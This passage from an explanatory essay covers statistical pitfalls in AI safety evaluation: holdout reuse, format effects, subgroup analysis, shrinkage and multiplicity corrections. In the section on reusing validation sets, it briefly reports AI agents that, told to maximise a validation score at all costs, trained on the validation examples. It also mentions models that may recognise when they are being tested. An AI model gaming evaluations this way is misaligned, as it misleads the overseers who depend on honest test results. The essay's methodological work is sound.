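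The analyst submitted only one final classifier. With k = 1 and 10,000 cases, the bound would put the score within 1.4 points of the truth, but the actual error was 13 points. The right k is the number of classifiers the analyst might have built if the holdout results had been different. About 3,200 variables passed the training check, and each then passed or failed on the holdout, so up to 2^3,200 classifiers were possible. The margin for that many is 33 points.

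So the way to keep a holdout useful is to limit how much it reveals. Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst works freely with the training data and asks the program for the accuracy of any classifier.
2. The program computes the accuracy on the training data and on the holdout. It compares the gap between them with a tolerance, such as 4 points, to which it adds a little random noise.
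3. If the gap is within the tolerance, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's data. This prevents the analyst from tuning a model to the quirks of particular cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the questions reveal a large gap. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a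 good classifier. Both simulations used a smaller tolerance than the proof requires, so they illustrate the method but don't confirm its formal guarantee.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler scheme, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit many models and watch a public ranking. The organiser scores each submission on the holdout and compares it with the best score so far. If the new model is clearly better, the organiser publishes its rounded score as the new best. Otherwise, as usually happens, the entrant learns only that the model did not clearly beat the best score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.

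Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that reports only whether a model beat the record, never its score. The analyst therefore learns nothing from the holdout except which attempts succeeded. If seven of 50 attempts set a new record, there are about 14 million possible patterns of success (the first attempt always counts as a record). The earlier formula still applies, with the number of patterns in place of the number of models. For 5,000 cases and an overall δ of 5% shared among the seven records, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh.

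### Whether reuse does harm in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years without such precautions, with less overfitting than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old test set mostly scored higher on the new one too, which suggests that overfitting to the old images was not the main cause of the drop. In the other, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

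These results are more reassuring for comparisons between models than for absolute failure rates. If a developer says that a new model is safer than its predecessor, it is encouraging that improvements carry over. But if the developer says that a model fails on 1% of harmful requests, the relevant finding is that accuracy dropped on new images collected in the same way.

AI agents now do some of this experimenting, and they can try far more variations than a person can. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent saw its score on a reused validation set. On all eight tasks, these scores stayed close to those on a separate holdout that the agents never saw. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best score so far.

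Bertran and colleagues think that reuse does little harm because successful strategies are simple. To test this, they had another agent compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A summary that short can carry little information about the quirks of a particular validation set. The experiment therefore offers an explanation for the lack of overfitting, but the formal guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 cases, 32 tokens give a margin of about 20 points.

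The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers let them see the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some agents then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, and fresh agents working from short summaries couldn't reproduce any of these 38 gains. Several things changed at once, including the instructions and, for some tasks, the size of the validation set, but the experiment still suggests that developers should worry more about access to test items than about repeated access to a score. AI developers have this riskier kind of access when they read the transcripts of failed safety tests and then train against those failures.

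*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines individual changes as well as the final result. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest. Each method of choosing among the changes used one fixed evaluation set throughout. The researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate cases and called it false if it brought no improvement there. With 2,000 evaluation cases, the worst method made false changes 20.7% of the time. Yet the true improvement in its final program averaged 6.7 points, and the evaluation set overstated this by only about half a point. A log of the accepted changes would still have been a poor guide to which ones worked.

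The proposed remedy, REUSE, reveals to the model proposing changes only which change was accepted, if any. It spreads a fixed error budget over every possible sequence of decisions, so the budget accounts for adaptive choices as well as the number of tests. REUSE accepted no false changes and matched the best methods, with a gain of 7.0 points.

A Bonferroni-style rule that ignored adaptive choices also accepted no false changes, so ordinary selection and repeated testing probably caused most of the errors in this experiment. But that rule gained only 2.4 points with 2,000 evaluation cases. It divided a 5% error budget equally among 1,600 possible comparisons, or 0.00003 each. REUSE allocates more of its budget to early rounds, and its formula would give a first-round comparison about 0.0016. With 10,000 cases, the difference in gains nearly disappeared (6.9 points against 7.2).

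None of these experiments measured safety. Reusing a test is less likely to distort results in classification tasks with thousands of test cases and frequent errors. Safety evaluations often have a few hundred items and rare failures, so a repair that fixes five particular items can change the headline result.

### Fresh items for a finished model

Researchers who study people can rarely recruit another 2,000 volunteers whenever they want to check a finding. But once a model is finished, an AI developer can usually write or sample new prompts and run them the same day, so there is less need to ration a single holdout.

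A developer can check a suspicious subgroup result on new data without correcting for every other subgroup. In the earlier example, Swahili had the worst score of 40 languages, with failures on 13% of 400 prompts against a reference rate of 10%. The developer can treat this result as a lead, write 1,600 new Swahili prompts and test only Swahili. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a false positive is 5%, because the developer chose Swahili before the new data existed. If the true rate is 13%, the new test will detect the difference about 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for a test with the original 400 prompts.

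A test set is no longer fresh once someone acts on its results. If the developer retrains the model because of the new Swahili failures, it will need another new set to check the repair. SecureBio's retest of the repaired GPT-6.2 Astra variant would also have been more informative with new requests of a similar kind.

New items drawn from the same source can show only whether the result depended on the particular items in the first test, because everything else about the test stays the same. If a benchmark's questions and answers leaked into a model's training data, and the developer holds back a random half of the benchmark, the model was still trained on both halves and will do equally well on each. That agreement does not confirm the result. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantees assume the model had not already memorised the validation data, and they suggest using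 data collected after the model's training ended.

That would deal with leaked questions, but not with a model that recognises when it is being tested. If the model becomes more cautious in response to the style of the prompts, new prompts in the same style will trigger the same caution. A bias in how items were selected also carries over. For example, new jailbreaks from automated attackers aimed at OpenAI's older models would still favour the newer model.

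### When the format changes the score

New items also leave the format of the questions unchanged, and format can have a large effect on scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how test conditions affect safety scores. He tested six models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by letting it use tools or splitting a task into pieces. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data and published a list of later changes, including a sixth model and a different regression method.

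Two of the scaffolds had little effect. One let the model use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its answers. Each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. The third, map-reduce, splits each question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

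Some of that loss came from the test itself, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a set of 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and the fifth recovered none.

Gringras then ran a separate exploratory experiment with 220 questions, five models and 4,400 responses, asking each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

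| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist agreeing with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring and do not show that the models became safer without the answer options. This caveat hardly helps a reader of a system card, because a published score also comes from one format and one scoring method. Ten thousand new multiple-choice questions about sycophancy would make the 33.7% estimate very precise but would not help the reader predict the 53.3%.

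The format changed which model came first. In the multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the open-ended form, Opus led with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Averages can hide large changes in individual models. In the main study, map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

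Gringras also estimated how reliable a single overall safety score would be. His coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. A value of 1 would mean that the models would keep their relative positions on other benchmarks and scaffolds, and a value of 0 that their averages would not help predict those positions. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide partly because the calculation used only five models. This result gives no support for basing a release decision on an overall score, though it does not show that such a score is useless.

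The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0 when the data Gringras excluded for errors are added back. Most of the random variation (about 59%) came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Adding questions to the same four benchmarks would not average that out. Gringras projects a coefficient of about 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

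## Results broken down by subgroup

Many readers want results by subgroup because an overall score can hide differences between subgroups. They may want to know whether a subgroup's failure rate is too high, whether it differs from other subgroups' rates, or whether it is the highest. Readers can sometimes answer one of these questions from a result but not the others.

A failure rate is too high only in relation to some limit. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 10%. If the model fails on 20% of prompts in every language, its failure rate in Swahili is over the limit, even though it is the same as in the other languages. If the model instead fails on 3% of prompts in Swahili and 1% elsewhere, the Swahili rate is higher than the rest but still within the limit.

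Identifying the worst subgroup is harder, because some subgroup always comes last. Suppose a model fails on 13% of prompts in one language and 10% in each of 19 others, and the developer tests each language with 400 prompts. The truly worst language will have the highest measured failure rate only about 55% of the time.

### Significant in one subgroup but not in another

A common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and then compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model in two languages, using a separate random sample of 800 prompts for each model in each language.

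| Language | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96 (12%) | 64 (8%) | 4 points | 0.008 |
| Thai | 96 (12%) | 76 (9.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.11 |

The developer can't conclude that the new model is safer in Hindi but not in Thai without comparing the two improvements directly. They differ by 1.5 points. Their standard errors are 1.50 and 1.55 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.50² + 1.55²), or 2.2 points, and the p-value is 0.49. The data give almost no reason to think that the improvement differs between the languages.

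Statisticians call it an interaction when the size of an effect depends on the subgroup, and comparing the two improvements is an interaction test. Skipping this test can have serious consequences. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. The subgroup results suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women, but only 179 of the 585 patients were women. US regulators approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

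### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients who received aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 who did not, a 23% reduction with a p-value below 0.000001. The *Lancet* wanted to publish a table of subgroup results. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the investigators agreed on condition that the first line showed the results by star sign.

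| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Such results are unsurprising. If the deaths had been spread evenly over the 12 signs and aspirin had worked equally well for each, any given sign would have had only a one-in-three chance of showing a significant benefit, and there would have been about a 55% chance that at least one sign showed no benefit.

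An interaction test would not have prevented the mistake. Comparing Libra and Gemini with the other signs gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this overstates the evidence that aspirin works differently for them, because the investigators chose those two signs for having the least promising results. With 66 possible pairs of signs, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0008.

Before believing a subgroup effect, trialists therefore ask whether the investigators specified it in advance, how many subgroups they examined, whether an interaction test supports it, and whether other trials have replicated it. Peto is stricter than most. He would take a subgroup analysis somewhat more seriously if it were the only one in the protocol and the investigators had predicted the direction of the effect, but he warns that several planned analyses can still give badly wrong answers.

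Even opposite results in two subgroups can be due to chance. In *The prevention of progression of arterial disease and diabetes (POPADAD) trial*, the rate of the main outcome was 19% lower with aspirin among patients whose ankle blood pressure indicated arterial disease, and 28% higher among those with borderline readings. A test of whether aspirin's effect differed between the two subgroups gave a p-value of 0.089.

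AI developers can meet some of these criteria more easily than trialists can. A developer that publishes the same table of results by language for every model has specified its subgroups in advance. It can also replicate a worrying result by testing that language again on fresh prompts. The number of subgroups is a bigger problem, because a language table may have dozens of rows.

The comparison with star signs also has limits. Peto advises doctors to apply a trial's overall result to every subgroup and give little weight to the subgroup's own figures. This makes sense for star signs, since nobody has reason to think they affect how aspirin works. It doesn't make sense for languages, because a model shouldn't be assumed by default to be equally safe in all of them.

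### Why intersecting slices multiply

Evaluators have good reasons to examine results by subgroup. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately, but its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* gives scores in 16 languages, which allows 120 pairwise language comparisons for a single model.

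Checking one attribute at a time can still miss serious problems. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and an algorithm that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering.

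The remedy is to examine combinations of attributes, but their number grows quickly, with 2^d combinations for d yes-or-no attributes. A safety evaluation that covers 16 languages, four age groups, three genders and ten types of harm has 1,920 combinations. With 20,000 prompts, the developer has about ten for each. If the true failure rate is 10%, the standard error for each combination is 9.5 percentage points, so many combinations will show alarming results even if the model is equally safe for everyone.

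An auditor also cannot insist on equal treatment for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect algorithm is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong, so an auditor who defines groups after seeing the errors will always find unfairness. The groups therefore have to come from a limited set of rules about people's attributes, such as every combination of age and gender.

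### Auditing many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods with statistical guarantees for auditing many overlapping groups, either by certifying them or by flagging them. To certify groups, an auditor gives a limit on how badly the model performs for each one, with a probability of, say, 95% that all the limits hold at once. To flag groups, the auditor lists those for which it seems to perform badly and controls the false discovery rate of the list. They accept the more lenient standard for flags because a false flag does less damage than a false certificate.

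The auditor sets the limits by resampling to estimate the largest chance variations across the groups, as in the Romano-Wolf procedure. Results for small groups vary the most and would usually produce these maxima, so Cherian and Candès rescale the variations by group size. Large groups then get narrower margins than small groups.

To flag groups, they calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The null hypothesis is that the group's result is worse than a reference value by no more than a set tolerance, so the auditor does not flag trivial gaps. They prove that the procedure works in large samples for pass/fail outcomes, which many safety benchmarks use. The proof allows groups to overlap but requires the reference value to be known in advance.

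Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The new audit looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the rate of this error was at least 5 percentage points above average. Among black defendants, these errors were concentrated in the younger groups, and the audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race.

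These guarantees are less reliable in small samples. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès set the chance of any false certificate at 10%, but the actual rate was 17% with 400 cases and 9.5% with 1,600.

### When the developer chooses the groups

The person choosing the groups may prefer one answer to another, which makes possible the fairness hacking that Mayo discusses. Scientists usually search for a significant result, but Meding and Hagendorff (2023) point out in *Fairness Hacking* that a company that wants to look fair has the opposite incentive.

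One example is a model that predicts how much medical care people will use. On one measure of fairness, racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant.

Meding and Hagendorff present this as a reason to correct for multiple comparisons. But a correction can also help a company that would rather find nothing. If the company had planned to test only race, the family would contain one test and the gap would be significant. If it added 133 attributes that nobody had asked about, the same gap could no longer be significant after correction.

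A developer can get a similar effect by merging slices. If a model fails on 13% of prompts in Swahili and 10% in each of four other languages, a single row for all five will show 10.6%. With 400 prompts per language, that is within one standard error of 10%.

No correction can stop a developer from switching between definitions of fairness. On the medical data, four of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against white people and the other eight against black people. All 12 may be accurate, because they define fairness differently and some definitions cannot be satisfied together. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the attributes and the measure before the analysis.

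### Pulling noisy results towards the average

The methods so far adjust the threshold or the margin around a subgroup's score but leave the score unchanged. Shrinkage moves the score itself towards the overall average, and moves noisier scores further. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that shrinkage can replace the usual corrections.

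Suppose a model responds safely to 94% of prompts overall but only 88% in one subgroup, with a standard error of 3 points (about 117 prompts). Suppose too that the true rates of subgroups vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points, called the spread. A real gap of 6 points would then be very unusual, so the observed gap is probably a smaller real gap combined with bad luck. The weight given to the subgroup's own result is

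w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²) = 4 / (4 + 9) = 4/13

and the new estimate is 94 − (4/13) × 6, or about 92%. Its standard deviation is 1.7 points, compared with 3 for the raw score.

| Standard error | Spread between subgroups | Weight on the subgroup's own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0 points | 0% | 94.0% |
| 3 points | 2 points | 31% | 92.2% |
| 1 point | 2 points | 80% | 89.2% |
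| 3 points | 6 points | 80% | 89.2% |

A hierarchical statistical model estimates the average score, the spread of true scores across subgroups, and each subgroup's score together. It estimates the spread from how much the observed scores vary beyond what noise would produce. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 3.6 points and noise alone would produce one of 3, the spread is √(3.6² − 3²), or about 2 points. Peto's advice to rely on the overall result amounts to assuming that the spread is close to zero.

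Gelman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the real differences were small compared with the noise. Without a correction, at least one of the 28 comparisons between schools was significant in 47% of the simulations. With a hierarchical model, this happened in 5%. Of the significant comparisons, 63% had the right sign without a correction and 89% with the model.

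Shrinkage, unlike a Bonferroni correction, has less effect when the subgroups clearly differ. In a comparison of mathematics scores across US states, a hierarchical model that used shrinkage found a larger number of clear differences than a method that controlled the false discovery rate.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute has developed software for fitting these models to AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES*, particularly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points. They argue that no separate correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because the model estimates all the results at once.

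The statistical model's definition of the average matters because shrinkage pulls subgroup scores towards it. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, because most are from the reasoning tests, whereas the overall HiBayES estimate is midway between the two domains. In a safety evaluation with mostly English prompts, a pooled average would be close to the English score, and shrinkage would pull every other language's score towards it.

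HiBayES also requires a prior, a statement made before seeing the data of which values are plausible. Critics object that priors are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them, and can check beforehand whether a prior implies sensible results.

Those checks are important for small subgroups. The prior in the coding and reasoning example assumed little variation between domains, but with thousands of questions the data easily outweighed it. If a developer used the same prior for subgroups that average 94%, the prior would make a spread of more than about 1 point unlikely. With a spread of 1 point, the estimate for the subgroup that scored 88% would be 93.4%.

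One rule used by Luettgau and colleagues is unsuitable for small subgroups. They conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Subgroups with fewer prompts have wider intervals, which more easily contain the others, so applying this rule to subgroups would make a finding of equal performance more likely when there is less data.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) as NIST AI 800-3. The report applies generalized linear mixed models, a broad class that includes hierarchical models, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A claim that a model is less safe in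 Swahili is usually about the larger population, so it needs a wider interval than a claim about the benchmark's own questions.

These models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. An AI system might have a 10% failure rate on two types of harm, but always fail on the same few prompts for one type and occasionally fail on any prompt for the other. A developer would probably need to fix the two problems differently.

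Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models help with safety data. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray used one on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts and reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. However, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* notes that such models remain rare in AI evaluation.

### What if the subgroup really is worse?

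Shrinkage can hide the subgroup that an evaluation should find. If the true rate for the subgroup in the example is 88%, its estimate will still average about 92% over repeated tests. Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all subgroups from 3 points to 1.7, but increases it for this subgroup from 3 points to about 4.3.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian estimates of fairness may be more accurate, but argues that they do not permit the same ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. One reason to agree is that a confidence interval can be calculated from a group's own data alone, while a shrunken Bayesian estimate for a minority also depends on how well the model performs for everyone else.

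The usual reply is that if subgroups' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a true score 6 points below average should be very rare. So most subgroups that score 88% on such a small test will really be closer to 92%. This holds when the subgroups are broadly alike, but not when one differs in kind, such as a language that the developer left out of safety training.

Gelman and colleagues note that a better model can account for such differences by pulling each subgroup's estimate towards a value predicted from the subgroup's characteristics instead of a common average. If languages with little training text average 89%, and the spread around that figure is still 2 points, the estimate for the subgroup becomes 88.7%. With enough data to lower the standard error to 1 point, even the simple model gives 89.2%.

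The developer should also publish the raw score and not base a decision on the shrunken estimate alone. If the minimum acceptable rate is 90% and the shrunken estimate is 92%, the same statistical model still gives about a 10% chance that the true rate is below the minimum. For a serious harm, that chance may justify retesting the subgroup before release.

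## Correcting for multiplicity when the finding is a harm

Data miners worry mainly about false positives. If they overlook a real pattern, a later study can still find it. A developer checking whether a new model has become less safe for some subgroup has more to fear from missing a real decline, because the less safe model would then reach users, whereas a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

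Suppose the old model fails on 2% of prompts in one subgroup and the new model on 5%, and the developer runs 500 prompts on each. A one-sided test for deterioration detects the change about 83% of the time at the 5% threshold. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 subgroups, the threshold is 0.25% and the test detects the change only about 41% of the time. To get back to 83%, the developer would need about 1,050 prompts per model in every subgroup, more than twice as many.

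If this is the only real change among the 20 subgroups, the two policies compare as follows.

| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the regression | 17% | 59% |
| Average number of false alarms | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The correction prevents 0.9 false alarms on average but raises the chance of a miss by 42 percentage points. It is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm might require a thousand more prompts and a day of someone's time. A miss means three extra failures in every 100 such requests for as long as the model is in use, so for most harms a miss is probably much more than 2.2 times as bad.

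The case for correcting is stronger when regressions are rare. If only one release in ten contains such a regression and the others contain none, the break-even ratio rises to about 23. A developer might then correct when testing for rude answers, but would be unlikely to when testing for help with weapons.

### How drug regulators treat side effects

Drug trials face the same conflict. A company tests whether its drug works, usually on one or two main outcomes, and also compares treated and untreated patients on a long list of possible side effects.

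The main European guidance on this is *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from EMEA, now called the European Medicines Agency. EMEA requires companies to control the family-wise error rate for claims that a drug works whenever they could pick the most favourable of several results. But when many tests are used to flag possible risks, it calls an adjustment "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It sees little use for p-values in this setting, because a large difference in a serious side effect is worrying whatever its p-value. EMEA accepts that skipping the adjustment leaves the false positive rate uncontrolled, and expects reviewers to judge each flag by what they know of the drug's pharmacology.

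The rule changes if the company wants to make a safety claim, for instance that its drug causes less bleeding than a rival drug. The company must then test bleeding as strictly as it tests the drug's benefits. EMEA makes an exception if the result instead suggests a harm, so the same measurement can need a correction when it supports the company's claim but not when it counts against the drug.

ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that the US FDA also publishes, is less categorical. It accepts the use of p-values to flag results and describes adjustments for multiplicity as appropriate, but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern". A Type II error is a failure to detect a real effect. The guideline also notes that researchers generally require stronger evidence to stop a trial early because the drug works than because it seems harmful.

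Under this approach, a developer that announces an improvement in one of 20 subgroups should correct for the other 19, but need not do so when it flags a regression. Knowledge of how the developer built the model can help readers judge whether a regression is real, as pharmacology does for a drug's side effects. For example, a worse score in Amharic is more credible if the new safety training contained no Amharic.

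Retesting a subgroup is much easier than repeating a drug trial, so AI developers have even more reason than drug companies to flag possible harms freely. But a regulator also reviews a new drug's side effects, whereas AI developers mostly review their own flags and have an interest in dismissing them.

### The cost of false alarms

Uncorrected flags soon become a burden to investigate. Suppose a developer runs 16 safety evaluations with 20 subgroups each, or 320 comparisons, and the failure rate has really risen from 2% to 5% in four subgroups. Without a correction, the developer will find 3.3 of the four on average, along with about 16 false alarms. Because about five in six flags are false, investigators may become careless about the real ones. They may also try to fix a subgroup that had no problem, for example by training the model to refuse more of its requests, which would make the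 model less useful to those users.

Mehrotra and Heyse (2004) raise the same objection in medicine, where too many false positives can "needlessly complicate the safety profile of a safe drug or vaccine". With the statistician John Tukey, they developed a compromise that Tukey named Double FDR, and illustrated it with data from three vaccine trials. The method controls the false discovery rate but takes into account the natural groups that side effects fall into, such as those of the heart or the skin. If several side effects in one group look worse, each becomes more credible.

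The original method relied on simulations to control the false discovery rate. According to the statistical software company JMP, a later version by Mehrotra and Adewale avoids the simulations by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure three times. The analyst applies it within each group and then across the groups. Carragher explains in *c212.DFDR* that the analyst then pools the tests from the groups that passed and applies the procedure again to this smaller family.

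A developer could treat types of harm as the groups. The invented p-values below are from comparisons of a new model with its predecessor in five languages for each of four types of harm. For the last column, the analyst multiplies each p-value by five, divides the product by the p-value's rank within its group, and takes the smallest result in each group.

| Type of harm | p-values in five languages | Adjusted p-value for the group |
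|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.002, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035, 0.30 | 0.010 |
| Fraud | 0.030, 0.25, 0.48, 0.66, 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Weapons | 0.09, 0.21, 0.44, 0.71, 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Hate | 0.15, 0.33, 0.52, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.75 |

With four groups, the threshold for the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.0125, so the self-harm group passes and the others fail. The final round covers only the five self-harm tests, and four of them pass. An ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on all 20 tests would flag only the result with p = 0.002, and testing without correction would flag five.

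The method helps most when a problem is broad. It drops the fraud result of 0.030 but keeps the self-harm result of 0.035, because other results in the self-harm group are also worrying. A real regression confined to one language and one type of harm would have no such support from related results. The choice of groups also matters. A model with too little training in Zulu may do worse in Zulu on every type of harm, and a developer that grouped results only by harm would split the evidence across four groups.

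### When AI models search for patterns of behaviour

False alarms become a bigger problem when AI models do the searching, because they can propose more patterns than people have time to check. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such searches at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, by having one model question another and report general patterns in its behaviour. The five tasks were harmless, and included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding situations in which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour.

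They first tried five existing search methods, from asking the target model about itself to using an agent that kept a research log. To see how many of the reported patterns were real, they retested each one with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

They then added a correction to each method, which works in three steps:

1. The searching model spends half of its query budget looking for patterns and lists its candidates, up to a maximum set in advance.
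2. The other half pays for new queries, divided equally among the candidates. A statistical test on the new answers gives each candidate a p-value, which a formula converts into an e-value (larger e-values mean stronger evidence).
3. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values decides which candidates to report.

The new queries act as a holdout set, and e-values suit the task because patterns in one model's behaviour are often related.

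The correction brought the false discovery rates close to the 10% target, though some exceeded it on individual tasks. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. If a search returned 50 patterns with a false discovery rate of 70%, 15 of them would be true. After a correction with these average effects, it would return about 11 patterns, about ten of them true. The developer would lose about five real patterns and avoid about 34 false ones.

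That trade-off is good for recipes and cats, but might not be for five ways a model endangers users. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of correcting for multiple comparisons. The original methods ran no statistical tests and relied on the searching model's judgement, so part of the improvement came from testing the patterns at all. Part of the loss presumably came from using only half the budget for the search. Madras and colleagues also tried a rule that tests every pattern against the same threshold, however many patterns there are. This rule does not control the false discovery rate, but they found it did reasonably well on both false and true discoveries.

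Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries. The correction described above requires the analyst to set a maximum number of candidates in advance, and setting it too high makes every candidate harder to confirm. With a maximum of 100 and a target of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 1,000 to pass on its own. If the search tests only 20 patterns, a maximum of 20 would have lowered that threshold to 200.

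DISCO counts the patterns at the end instead. It tests one pattern at a time, multiplying together the e-values from successive batches of queries, and stops when the product passes an upper limit or after a set number of batches. Because the number of patterns then depends on the data, in the standard version the part of the program that chooses what to test next receives only a rough grade for each pattern, such as whether its product has passed the limit, and never the target model's answers. Averaged over the five tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods that guarantee a 10% false discovery rate. The guarantee is not complete, because its conditions fail about 3% of the time.

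Testing on new queries also works for a table of subgroups. In the example of 20 subgroups with one real regression, the developer could flag results at the uncorrected 5% threshold, then retest each flagged subgroup with 1,000 new prompts per model and a 2.5% threshold. This would detect the regression about 79% of the time, compared with 41% with Bonferroni, and would produce 0.02 false alarms on average. The first round takes 20,000 prompts and the retests add about 3,600. Bonferroni would need about 42,000 prompts to reach similar power.

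### Regressions set aside as not significant

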